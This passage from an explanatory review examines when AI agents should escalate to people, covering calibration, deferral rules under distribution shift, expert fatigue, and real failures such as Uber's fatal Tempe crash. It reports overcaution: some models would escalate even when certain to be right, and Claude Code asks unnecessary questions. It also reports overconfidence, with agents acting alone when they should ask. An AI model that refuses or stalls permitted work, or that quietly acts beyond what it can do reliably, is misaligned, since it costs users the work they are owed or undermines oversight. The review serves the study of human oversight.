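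Hathidara then separated two skills: telling easy tasks from hard ones, and telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. On ALFWorld, training improved only the first. Before training, the agent almost always stated 50% confidence at the first step. Afterwards, its first estimate somewhat predicted which tasks it would fail. This could help it decide whether to accept a task, but would not help it notice when an attempt at a manageable task had gone wrong.

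In a second experiment, on a set of text-based games called TextWorld, the agent did get better at telling good attempts from bad ones early on. But Hathidara trained the agent again in TextWorld, so the result shows that the training method works in a second environment, not that an agent trained in one environment can predict its failures in another.

### Does Claude Code stop on the right tasks?

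Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 500,000 interactive sessions and found that Claude Code asks questions more often than users interrupt it. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted more on complex tasks, but their interruptions rose more slowly.

Most of the common reasons for stopping had little to do with expecting to fail. Claude Code most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%), gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), ask for credentials or access (12%) or get approval (11%). An agent can ask these questions at sensible moments without knowing that its code is wrong.

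The data cannot show whether Claude Code stopped on the right tasks. Suppose 20 out of 100 sessions need a question, and two agents each ask in 20 sessions. An agent that picks exactly the right sessions has the same question rate as one that picks at random and catches only 4 of the 20 on average. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect how often it asks. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and perhaps Claude Code should have asked first in some of these cases.

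To test whether an agent knows when it needs help, researchers need tasks for which they already know whether a question is necessary. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, created two such benchmarks by removing necessary details from half of the tasks. An agent's score depends on what share of its questions were necessary and what share of the incomplete tasks it asked about. Matsnev had five models report one number for their confidence in the next action and another for whether the request was missing details. On the household tasks, this raised the score by 73% on average compared with reporting a single confidence number. A single number can be low because the task is hard or because the request is unclear, and asking the user mainly helps when the request is unclear.

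## What does misplaced confidence cost an agent that decides for itself when to escalate?

An overconfident agent in effect uses a lower escalation threshold than the one its operator chose. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove this for an agent that reports confidence p + μ when its true chance of being right is p, where μ is constant. The agent acts alone when p + μ reaches the threshold τ, so it acts alone once p reaches τ − μ. If the threshold is 0.9 and confidence is 10 points too high, the agent acts alone on every task it has at least an 80% chance of getting right.

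They also prove that expected cost rises with the size of the bias, in either direction. In the notation of the first section, where an error costs c_w and a question c_l, acting on a task below the threshold costs more than asking by

(1 − p) × c_w − c_l = c_w × (τ − p).

A small bias changes the decision only on tasks just below the threshold, where the choice hardly matters. A larger bias also changes it on tasks further below, where the wrong choice loses more. If tasks are equally common at every p in this range, doubling the bias quadruples the extra loss.

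An underconfident agent asks for help with tasks it should have handled alone. If an error counts as a loss of 10 units and a question as a loss of 1, an unnecessary question wastes at most 1 unit, while acting out of overconfidence instead of asking can waste up to 9.

### When one task in ten changes

A shift often affects only some of an agent's tasks. Suppose an agent with these costs, and therefore a threshold of 0.9, reports 95% confidence on each of 1,000 tasks. It is right on 95% of the 900 familiar tasks but only 65% of the 100 shifted ones. The agent acts on all of them and makes 45 errors on the familiar tasks and 35 on the shifted ones. Acting on a shifted task costs 3.5 units on average, compared with 1 for asking. The table compares three policies, assuming that the person always answers correctly.

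| Policy | Questions | Errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on every task | 0 | 80 | 800 |
| Ask about every task | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Ask only about the shifted tasks | 100 | 45 | 550 |

An operator who monitors only the escalation rate will see no change, because the agent asked no questions when all its tasks were familiar and still asks none. Checking a random sample of results would show that accuracy had fallen from 95% to 92%, but that is still above the threshold, so acting alone would seem justified.

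The expected calibration error (ECE) is only 0.03 in this example. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) explains that ECE gives a loose upper limit on what people lose by trusting miscalibrated probabilities. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) evaluates predictions by the payoff from the decisions based on them. But even an agent that knew "95%" now meant 92% would still act on every task. The avoidable 250 units come from treating two different groups alike, which a check of average calibration cannot reveal.

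Feedback from people may not reveal it either. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system that learns its accuracy at each confidence level from completed expert reviews. If the agent in the example relied on such reviews, it would get none at 95% confidence unless it sometimes asked for help anyway.

### When can a higher threshold help?

A higher threshold works if the shift inflates confidence without changing the order of the scores. Suppose every score is 5 points too high, so that only 90% of tasks scored at 95% are safe. Raising the threshold from 90% to 95% restores the right decisions. Recalibration that lowers every score by 5 points has the same effect.

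An operator may know only roughly how miscalibrated an agent could be. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, choose the decision threshold that minimises the worst-case loss for a given amount of miscalibration. In their medical example, treatment is worthwhile above a 5% risk of illness, but a patient with a predicted risk of 4% should perhaps get it anyway, because missing an illness is much worse than treating someone unnecessarily. By the same reasoning, an agent whose errors are much worse than its questions should ask for help more readily when its confidence might be wrong. But the method requires a limit on the miscalibration, and an unexpected shift can push the miscalibration past any limit the operator assumed.

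In the example of 1,000 tasks, no threshold can separate the familiar tasks from the shifted ones, because they all have the same score. Raising the threshold to 0.96 would make the agent ask about every task, which would raise the total cost from 800 units to 1,000. When scores no longer rank safer tasks above riskier ones, a threshold can do no better than the better of always acting and always asking.

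In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained a language model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, then tested it on an equal mixture of familiar questions and questions from another dataset. At 60% confidence, the model was right about 80% of the time on familiar questions and 45% on unfamiliar ones. If an error is 2.5 times as bad as asking for help, the threshold for acting is 60% confidence. At that confidence, acting is on average half as bad as asking on the familiar questions, but almost 1.4 times as bad on the unfamiliar ones.

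The model's confidence ranked answers fairly well when all the questions came from one source, but less well when two groups of questions were mixed, because the same score meant a different chance of being correct in each group. To keep 80% of its answers correct, the model could answer only 48% of the mixed questions, while a perfect ranking would have allowed 75%. Kamath and colleagues raised the share answered to 56% with a second classifier that also considered the lengths of the passage and the answer. This classifier helped by changing the ranking, which a new threshold cannot do.

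Recalibration that preserves the order of the scores cannot do this either. Temperature scaling can slightly reorder cases when there are more than two classes, because softmax confidence depends on all the raw scores. But in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) found that on CIFAR-100 temperature scaling improved ECE but left the shortfall from a perfect ranking largely unchanged. Ensembles of five networks reduced the shortfall most. Some recalibration methods, such as histogram binning, can even harm the ranking. Binning gives every score within a range the same value, which erases any useful order among them.

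Under shift, the level and the order of confidence scores usually get worse together. Rabanser and Papernot found that the shortfall widened as image corruption grew stronger, and also when a cancer classifier received tissue images from a different hospital. In Lehmann and colleagues' satellite tests, discarding the least confident predictions eventually stopped helping, and average accuracy under the heaviest cloud was 15%. An agent facing such images should ask about every one unless an error is hardly worse than a question.

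### How language models choose when to escalate

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on records of human decisions. The models predicted, for example, whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, or whether people would label a comment toxic. Each model then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate.

The prompt included the accuracy of a simple rule for similar cases, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers compared cases with different accuracy figures to estimate each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. The threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano. For two models the estimate was above 100%, so the fitted line predicts that they would usually escalate even if they were certain to be right.

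The prompts did not specify how bad an error was compared with asking, so these thresholds reflect the models' default behaviour. GPT-5-mini acted as if an error were about twice as bad as asking, and GPT-5-nano as if it were about 11 times as bad. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. An operator who replaces one model with another may therefore change the threshold without knowing it.

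The researchers then removed the accuracy figure and inferred each model's belief about its own accuracy from how often it escalated. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. This method assumes that removing the figure changes the model's belief but not its threshold for escalating.

GPT-5-mini's bias varied widely between conditions. Its average estimate of its accuracy was 80%, close to the actual 78%, but its estimates ranged from 38 points too low on loan applications to 27 points too high on comments. These errors largely cancelled out, so correcting the average would have changed almost nothing.

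Telling a model how bad an error is compared with asking for help improved its decisions more when it could also reason at length. If an error is four times as bad as asking, the model should ask when its confidence is below 0.75. Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice in 62% of cases by default, 64% when the prompt stated this ratio, and 79% when it also used extended reasoning. For GPT-5-mini, the figures were 65%, 76% and 87%.

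Fine-tuning worked even better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B to read the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the relative cost of an error, and escalate if the result exceeded 1. The fine-tuned model made almost every decision correctly, including those about film recommendations, which were not in its training data.

Without the accuracy figure, the share of correct decisions fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. Those guesses did little harm when an error was 50 times as bad as asking, because the threshold was 98% and the model escalated anyway. When an error was only four times as bad, the guesses were at or above the 75% threshold, and the share of correct decisions fell to between 48% and 68%.

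Distribution shift creates this problem in practice, because accuracy figures come from past cases and nobody yet knows the accuracy on new ones. An outdated figure can be as harmful as a missing one. Suppose the prompt gives an accuracy of 91%, the true accuracy has fallen to 65%, and an error is ten times as bad as asking. The fine-tuned model would multiply 10 by the 9% error rate, get 0.9, and act because the result is below 1. The true error rate of 35% gives 3.5, so the model should ask.

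### A limit on the cost of miscalibration

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's theorem covers a constant bias, while *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) gives a result for errors that vary from case to case. In Shaikh's setting, a small "junior" model can hand a task to a stronger "senior" model partway through. At each step, the junior uses signals such as its token probabilities to update B̂, its belief that its finished answer will be right. B is the best possible belief given the same signals.

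If the junior has finished its answer, it should escalate when its belief is below

q − γ / L

where q is the senior's success rate, γ the cost of escalating and L the cost of a wrong answer. If the senior is always right, this is the threshold from the first section, 1 − c_l / c_w. Earlier in the task the threshold is higher, because escalating also saves the cost of the remaining steps.

At this threshold, the average extra cost of using B̂ instead of B, called the regret, is at most

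L × average of |B − B̂|.

The miscalibrated belief causes a loss only when B and B̂ fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The loss is then L times the distance from B to the threshold, which cannot exceed L times the distance from B to B̂. In the example of 1,000 tasks, the belief is 30 points too high on a tenth of them, so the average distance from B to B̂ is 0.03. The loss can therefore be at most 10 × 0.03 = 0.30 units per task, and the actual loss is 0.25.

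This calculation assumes that the agent's signals contain enough information to identify the shifted tasks. If the signals were the same for both groups, the best possible belief would be 92% for every task, and the regret would be zero despite the 35 errors on shifted tasks. The bound therefore applies to the loss from misreading the available signals, but not to the loss from information missing from them.

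The simple bound applies only to a threshold rule that compares escalating now with finishing the task alone. That rule ignores the value of waiting for more evidence, and in a simulation it escalated 62% of tasks at the first token. A rule that accounted for waiting reached 96.0% accuracy while escalating 40% of tasks, whereas the simpler rule reached 93.4% while escalating 68%.

Shaikh's proof that a threshold rule is optimal assumes that the signals are independent given the outcome and that the senior succeeds equally often on every task. Real token probabilities violate the first assumption, and hard tasks tend to violate the second. Estimating B̂ also requires labelled runs. More runs make the estimate more accurate, but only for conditions like those in which the developer collected them.

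In another simulation, Shaikh assigned the same signals as successful tasks to as many as 30% of the tasks the junior would fail. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the escalation rate fell from 47% to 37%. An operator might take the lower rate as a sign that the agent needed less help.

Shaikh also tested a simpler version, with a constant threshold, on 257 programming tasks. The junior solved 62% of them alone and the senior 81%. With escalation on 37% of tasks, the pair solved 75%. Escalating a random 37% would have given about 69%, so using the junior's belief added roughly 6 points. The senior failed on 43 of the 97 tasks that the junior failed, which shows how unrealistic it can be to assume that the senior's success rate is constant. Shaikh fitted and evaluated the belief on different tasks from the same set, so the test does not show how the method would perform under shift.

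### When is an imperfect trigger worth having?

An agent that asks for help at roughly the right times can still be much safer than one that never asks. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) told agents built on 12 models to quit whenever they could not rule out harm or needed more information. Across 144 simulated tasks with tools such as bank accounts and door locks, average safety rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by 0.03. Just mentioning the option to quit raised safety by 0.17.

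The benefit depended on whether the model followed the instruction. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22. Llama 3.1 8B never quit, and its safety score did not improve. But Bonagiri and colleagues used only risky tasks with missing details, where stopping is often right, so the small loss of helpfulness does not show how often the same instruction would interrupt ordinary work.

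An escalation trigger can be useful without being calibrated. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) gives an example of a miscalibrated predictor that does at least as well in every decision problem as a perfectly calibrated but less informative one. The trigger's usefulness depends on how often the agent would have been wrong on the tasks it hands over and how often it is wrong on the tasks it keeps. If an error is R times as bad as a question, the trigger beats never asking when the error rate on the tasks handed over is above 1/R, and it beats always asking when the error rate on the tasks kept is below 1/R.

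*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) gives the figures needed to calculate this range for GPT-4o. The model answered 64% of a set of factual questions correctly. When it had the option to abstain, it did so on 85% of the questions it had got wrong and 65% of those it had got right. It had therefore been wrong on about 42% of the questions it declined and 20% of those it kept. If the model asked a person each time it abstained, it would do better than by always asking or never asking when an error was between about 2.4 and 5 times as bad as asking. It should never ask below that range and always ask above it.

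A shift can move this range even if the trigger works as well as before. Suppose GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 40% while it still abstained on 85% of wrong answers and 65% of right ones. Its upper limit would fall from 5 to 2.5. If an error is four times as bad as asking, the operator should use the trigger before the shift but have the model ask every time after it.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, with 1 point for a right answer, none for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong one. The models abstained barely more often as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100 points. When Wang and colleagues applied the correct threshold to the models' stated confidence to decide when to abstain, all ten scored better at penalties of 10 or more. On a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, GPT-5-nano's average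 rose from −0.69 to −0.004 and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17. But all ten scores were still negative, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher, at zero.

Always asking is practical only if people have time to answer. In the system studied in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, questions pile up when they arrive faster than the experts can review them, so the best policy depends on both the length of the queue and the agent's confidence. If a shift makes many more tasks doubtful, the experts may have time for only a fraction of them, and the agent must rely on its ranking to choose which to send.

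## What happens to systems trained to defer to people when conditions change?

Most of the escalation rules so far compare an agent's confidence with a threshold and treat the person as equally reliable on every task. Learning to defer also takes account of where the person is strong or weak. Developers train a classifier and a deferral rule together on past cases, with records of both the correct answer and the answer a human expert gave. Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Defer to a Population*, describe the goal as minimising the average of

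(1 − r(x)) × [h(x) ≠ y] + r(x) × [m ≠ y]

where h(x) is the classifier's answer to input x, m the expert's answer and y the correct one. Each square bracket equals 1 if the answer in it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The rule r(x) is 1 when the system defers and 0 when it doesn't, so the formula counts the classifier's errors on the cases it keeps and the expert's errors on the rest.

The ideal rule is to defer whenever the expert's chance of being right on an input is at least as high as the classifier's. If the classifier has an 85% chance of being right about an X-ray, the system should pass it to a radiologist who is right 90% of the time on such images, but not to one who is right 80% of the time.

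Training can't minimise the formula directly, because errors jump between 0 and 1 and give no gradient to follow. The usual substitute adds a "defer" output to the classifier's ordinary classes and minimises

−log p_y − [m = y] × log p_defer

where p_y and p_defer are the softmax probabilities of the correct class and of deferring, and [m = y] is 1 if the expert was right. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, show that this leads to the ideal rule. If the classifier's best answer has a 70% chance of being right and the expert an 80% chance, the ideal outputs are 0.7/1.8 = 0.39 for that answer and 0.8/1.8 = 0.44 for "defer", so the system defers.

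A system trained to defer learns from past cases how likely the classifier and the expert each are to be right. Its estimate for the classifier can be wrong on new inputs, and its estimate for the expert can be wrong when the expert is new or tired.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of familiar images and the expert on 90%, so the system classifies them itself instead of deferring. A new scanner then lowers the classifier's accuracy to 60% and the expert's to 85%, but the system's accuracy estimates don't change. It still classifies every image itself and makes 40 errors per 100, where the expert would have made 15.

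In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) tested this kind of failure on photographs of the back of the eye, about 3% of which showed glaucoma. They compared two learned deferral methods with five that defer when an uncertainty score is too high, then added noise or blur to the test images.

*Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) introduced one of the learned methods, which feeds the outputs of an ensemble into a small network that either chooses a diagnosis or defers. In its original test, on chest X-rays, it matched the diagnostic performance of an earlier method while deferring 36% of patients instead of 69%. On the noisy eye photographs, however, it consistently deferred images it would have classified correctly and kept ones it got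 wrong. Even on clean images, it had learned to defer mostly eyes with glaucoma, whether or not it classified them well.

The other learned method was hard to control. Lowering the cost of deferral sometimes made it defer less often on the altered images.

The best results came from SWAG, which estimates a distribution over the network's weights from the values they take during training. Wundram and Baumgartner argue that uncertainty methods can't learn shortcuts for deciding what to defer, because they aren't trained to defer. But Monte Carlo dropout, also an uncertainty method, deferred the wrong images even without noise or blur.

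As tested, both learned methods applied a fixed penalty for deferring and used no records of an expert's answers, so the study provides little evidence about errors in estimating an expert's accuracy. It also couldn't test deferral on photographs from a new camera, because none of the models classified them acceptably.

### When the second model is no better

A cascade is a similar system in which a small model passes cases to a larger, more expensive one. Many cascades look only at the first model's confidence. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, analysed when this is enough. The ideal rule is to defer if

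P(second model is right | x) − P(first model is right | x) > c

where c is the cost of using the second model, measured in units of one error. If the second model is always right, this reduces to the escalation threshold from the first section, with the agent asking when its confidence is below 1 − c.

Confidence alone works as well as the ideal rule if the cases where the first model is least accurate are also those where the second model has the largest advantage. This condition holds when the second model is equally accurate on every case. It doesn't hold in the following example, which uses invented numbers.

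| Kind of case | First model right | Second model right | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the second model's specialty | 70% | 95% | 25 points |
| Outside its specialty | 50% | 40% | −10 points |
| Random labels, 100 classes | 1% | 1% | 0 points |

A rule based on the first model's confidence would defer the randomly labelled cases first, which gains nothing, then the cases outside the specialty, which loses accuracy, and finally the cases where deferring helps.

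Jitkrittum and colleagues reproduced both problems. In one experiment, the second model was trained on every available dog photograph but only 2% or 4% of the other images. In another, some classes had random training labels. They also tested a label shift. Up to 75 of 100 classes had only 50 training images each, compared with 500 for the rest, while the test set had equal numbers of every class. The larger model performed better on the rare classes, so deferral was most useful there.

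In all three settings, accuracy improved when a small extra network used the first model's outputs to predict the benefit of deferring. The extra network brought little or no gain when the second model was good at everything, and in one test it overfitted its training data. The study did not cover inputs outside the known classes.

A person can also be a specialist who knows only part of the subject, so an agent that sends them its least confident cases may be sending the wrong ones.

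### A different expert

Learned deferral systems are usually fitted to particular people. Tailor and colleagues warn that such a system "will break" if the expert's behaviour changes. Suppose a system learned to defer one type of skin lesion to a doctor who was right 95% of the time, while the classifier was right 85% of the time. If the doctor's replacement is right only 70% of the time and the system keeps deferring, it will make 15 more errors per 100 cases than if it let the classifier decide.

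One solution is to train on many experts and give the deferral rule a small sample of the current expert's answers. A radiologist could supply this sample by diagnosing a few old cases before starting a shift. In a simulation with experts who were right 1%, 80% or 95% of the time, an ordinary system deferred the same cases whichever expert was available. A system trained on many experts never deferred to the worst one, and it sent the best one all the cases in the group where the classifier was no better than chance.

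Tailor and colleagues then tested the method on everyday photographs, traffic signs and skin lesions, with samples of 50 to 140 answers. Half of the simulated experts in the test had not appeared in training. The adaptive system was more accurate than one fitted to the average expert, but its advantage shrank as the experts' specialties became more alike.

The method assumes that new experts come from the same population as the old ones. When the system had no sample, it kept nearly 99% of cases instead of deferring them, which the paper calls a safe decision. That is reasonable if the classifier is working normally, but if the inputs have also changed, the system acts alone when its classifier is least reliable.

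### Experts who tire

The same person's accuracy can also change within a day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy patients correctly cleared, fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning.

Suppose a radiologist is right 98% of the time in the morning and 80% in the afternoon, while the classifier is right 86% of the time all day. A system given only the radiologist's average accuracy of 89% defers every case and gets 89% right. Deferring only in the morning would raise this to 92%.

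Mou and colleagues built a system that adjusts its deferrals during a session. It uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next. Its inputs include whether the expert was right on the latest deferred case. They tested the system with simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three real people labelling photographs. The table shows how often the combined system was right.

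| Deferral rule | Sharp late decline | Temporary lapse | Gradual decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores time | 90.4% | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| Separate rule for each point in the session | 93.8% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| Recurrent network with recent record | 93.7% | 93.7% | 94.8% |
| Recurrent network without recent record | 93.3% | 93.6% | 94.8% |

Most of the improvement came from learning when in the session each expert tended to make mistakes. The recent record added at most 0.36 points. It added more when the researchers gave the expert a temporary drop in accuracy that was absent from training, but still only up to 0.58 points in the case they highlight.

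The gains would probably be smaller for most people, because the three were among the 18 people, out of 2,571, whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of their session. When the researchers replayed the three people's actual answers, the recurrent network gained 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points over the rule that ignores time, though the last gain could be due to chance. A test on chest X-rays also favoured the new system, but that test exaggerated the radiologists' fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart.

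The system can measure the expert's accuracy only on cases it defers, so if it stops deferring, it can't detect that the expert's accuracy has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally to check. They also assume the task itself doesn't change. If a new scanner made images harder for everyone, the expert's measured accuracy would fall, and the system might keep more cases even though its own accuracy had fallen too.

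Deferring to people can tire them. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, trained a deferral rule that accounts for how many cases the expert has already handled. One of their simulated experts starts at 90% accuracy, peaks at 100% and then declines towards 70%. At the same coverage, the rule was more accurate than earlier methods on four image datasets, including with simulated experts whose fatigue followed a new pattern. But a system needs some idea of how many of the hardest cases are still to come if it is to save an expert's attention for them, and a distribution shift can change that number.

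### Queues for the expert

When experts are overloaded, each deferral also delays the cases behind it. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* includes this delay in the threshold:

threshold = 1 − M(b) / c_e

where b is the number of cases already waiting, c_e the cost of an error and M(b) the cost of adding one more case. M(b) includes the expert's time and the extra waiting.

In the paper's experiments, an error costs 1 unit, a review costs 0.25, and each waiting case costs 0.03 per round. The experts have a 35% chance of completing a review in any round. For the last case of a session, the formula works out as

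threshold = 0.75 − 0.03 × (b + 0.65) / 0.35.

This gives a threshold of 0.69 when no cases are waiting and 0.27 when five are. An agent with a 50% chance of being right should therefore ask in the first situation and act alone in the second.

When a shift makes many cases doubtful at once, the queue for human review grows and the confidence threshold for acting alone drops, so the agent keeps cases it is likely to get wrong. Robotaxis sent a surge of requests for human help during the 2025 San Francisco blackout. Adjusting the threshold can only minimize the harm from a shortage of reviewers.

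The system in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* learns a language model's accuracy only from completed reviews, so a few correct answers early on could make its estimate too high. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time at some confidence level, but the first three answers that experts review happen to be correct. A system that relied on this record would stop asking experts for reviews at that level, so it would never get the data to correct its estimate. The paper's learning algorithm avoids this by using a cautious lower estimate of accuracy, which rises only as reviews accumulate.

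The researchers tested it in simulations of 100,000 queries, using the answers of two small Qwen models. They measured confidence as the share of 20 sampled answers that agreed. On a set of medical questions, even unanimous answers were right only 79% of the time for one model and 68% for the other. The researchers measured each policy's losses relative to a policy that knew the true accuracies from the start. By this measure, a policy that treated the share of agreeing answers as a probability lost 20 to 65 times as much as the best learning algorithm. On two sets of mathematics problems, where agreement was more informative, the same policy did about as well as the main learning algorithm.

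But the algorithm assumes that its accuracy at each confidence level stays constant. Once it has enough evidence that a level is reliable, it rarely asks for reviews there, so it could miss a later fall in accuracy. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) allows the inputs, the costs and the available experts to change from one case to the next. The system still learns the outcome of whichever choice it makes, including when it acts alone. An agent that acts alone often gets no such feedback, because nobody checks its work.

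### Is a person any better on unfamiliar cases?

Most of these studies can't show what happens when conditions change, because they simulate the experts. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* the experts are always right. In the main tests by Mou and colleagues, an expert's accuracy depends on the time but not on the image, and Zhang and colleagues make it depend only on workload. None of these simulated experts finds unfamiliar cases harder than familiar ones.

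*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) measured real people's accuracy. Online workers and simple linear models predicted whether defendants would reoffend or break the terms of their pretrial release, and guessed people's professions from short biographies. The unfamiliar cases involved younger defendants or shorter biographies than any in the training data.

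| Task | People, familiar | Model, familiar | People, unfamiliar | Model, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial violations | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Professions | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

The shift removed most of the model's advantage on the first two tasks, but it didn't make people clearly better than the model on any task. Judges or recruiters might do better than online workers, and current models would probably do better than linear ones.

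People cope well with some changes. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) cites evidence that people are about as accurate on ImageNet-V2 as on the original ImageNet. A review of wrist-fracture research, *AI for detection, classification and prediction of loss of alignment*, describes a study in which radiologists performed about as well as the AI on data from the same source as its training data, and better than the AI on data from other sources. But *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), which tested 90 people on altered and unusual images, found that the best models were more accurate than people on most of the datasets.

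The same study found that people and models make different errors, so deferral can help even if the person is less accurate overall. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 unfamiliar cases right and a person gets 75. If the person is right on 15 of the model's 20 errors, deferring exactly those 20 cases would give 95 correct answers. Deferral can't help if the person also gets all 20 wrong.

Some questions depend on what the person wants. The kitchen robot's owner knows which bowl they meant, even if the kitchen is unfamiliar to the robot. When a question calls for expertise, the person's advantage is less certain. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) proposes sending people the cases that a separate detector flags as unfamiliar, because the system's estimate of whether the person or the algorithm would do better is also unreliable in those cases. Developers can adjust how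 unusual a case must be before the detector flags it, since the algorithm may still do better than the person on slightly unusual cases.

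## How have deployed systems failed in conditions they were not built for?

Investigations of real failures can show what was new about the situation, what sign of doubt the system gave, if any, whether it handed the decision to a person, and whether that person could respond in time. In one case, a car alerted its operator a fifth of a second before a fatal crash. Another car contacted remote staff but didn't wait for them, and a fleet of cars asked for help so often that staff could not keep up.

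Public records of these failures seldom include a confidence score. When people call a failed system "confident", they usually mean that it acted without signalling doubt. The software may have computed a high probability of being right, a low one that wasn't set to trigger a handover, or none at all. Most of these cases therefore can't show miscalibration in the strict sense.

A good case report can establish the order of events, sometimes to a hundredth of a second, and which part of the design caused them. It can also show that a safeguard was not enough on its own. But it can't establish how often such failures occur, because nobody counts the times the same system worked in unfamiliar conditions, and because dramatic failures are more likely to become public.

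### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an employee in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the woman | Software's response |
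|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Predicted no conflict with the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Assumed it was standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then switching between vehicle and unknown object | Assumed it was standing still or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Assumed it was standing still, then riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Planned to steer around it |
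| 1.2 | Bicycle | Detected an emergency and held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

Each time the software relabelled her, it discarded the positions it had recorded under the old label, so it could not work out that she was steadily crossing the road. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and Uber's design did not treat crossing the road as a likely goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk.

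Experience on a route does little to help a system handle a situation that its design leaves out. Uber's software was not designed to account for jaywalkers, even though its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and operators told investigators that they had met jaywalkers during tests. The company even trained operators to expect them.

The changing labels were a sign of trouble, much like disagreement between members of an ensemble, but they did not trigger a warning. The emergency itself did not trigger one at first either. When avoiding a collision would take hard braking, the software waited one second while it checked the hazard, because Uber was concerned that false alarms would cause unnecessary violent manoeuvres. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the software did not brake hard just to reduce the impact. In effect, Uber had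 set a high threshold for reacting to danger and relied on the operator to handle anything below it.

The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down from about six seconds before impact until about one second before. According to the NTSB, a driver could have stopped the car by braking at full force about two seconds before impact. The actual alert, 0.2 seconds before impact, came too late, and so would one at 1.2 seconds. An alert at 3.8 seconds, when the label began to switch back and forth, would have left just under two seconds to react. Whether such an alert would be practical depends on how often labels changed harmlessly on other trips, since operators soon learn to ignore an alarm that is usually false.

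The NTSB described the distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less closely the more reliable it seems. The operator had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Uber relied on its operators to respond to emergencies, though they had little to do on most trips. It had reduced the crew from two people to one the previous autumn, and supervisors rarely reviewed the video from the camera facing the operator.

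The car's factory-fitted emergency braking might have prevented the crash without any handover, but Uber switched it off during automated driving, partly because the braking system's radars could interfere with Uber's. Volvo, which built the car, simulated the crash with this braking on and perfectly working sensors. In the simulations, the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

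After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when its label changes, to account for jaywalking, and to brake in an emergency without delay. It reported no increase in false alarms. By then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph, so this does not show that the old delay was unnecessary at higher speeds.

### The Cruise robotaxi that moved again

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About 0.05 seconds later, it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

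Cruise (2024) filed two investigation reports on the crash with a California regulator. The engineering firm Exponent analysed the technical causes, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise had told the authorities.

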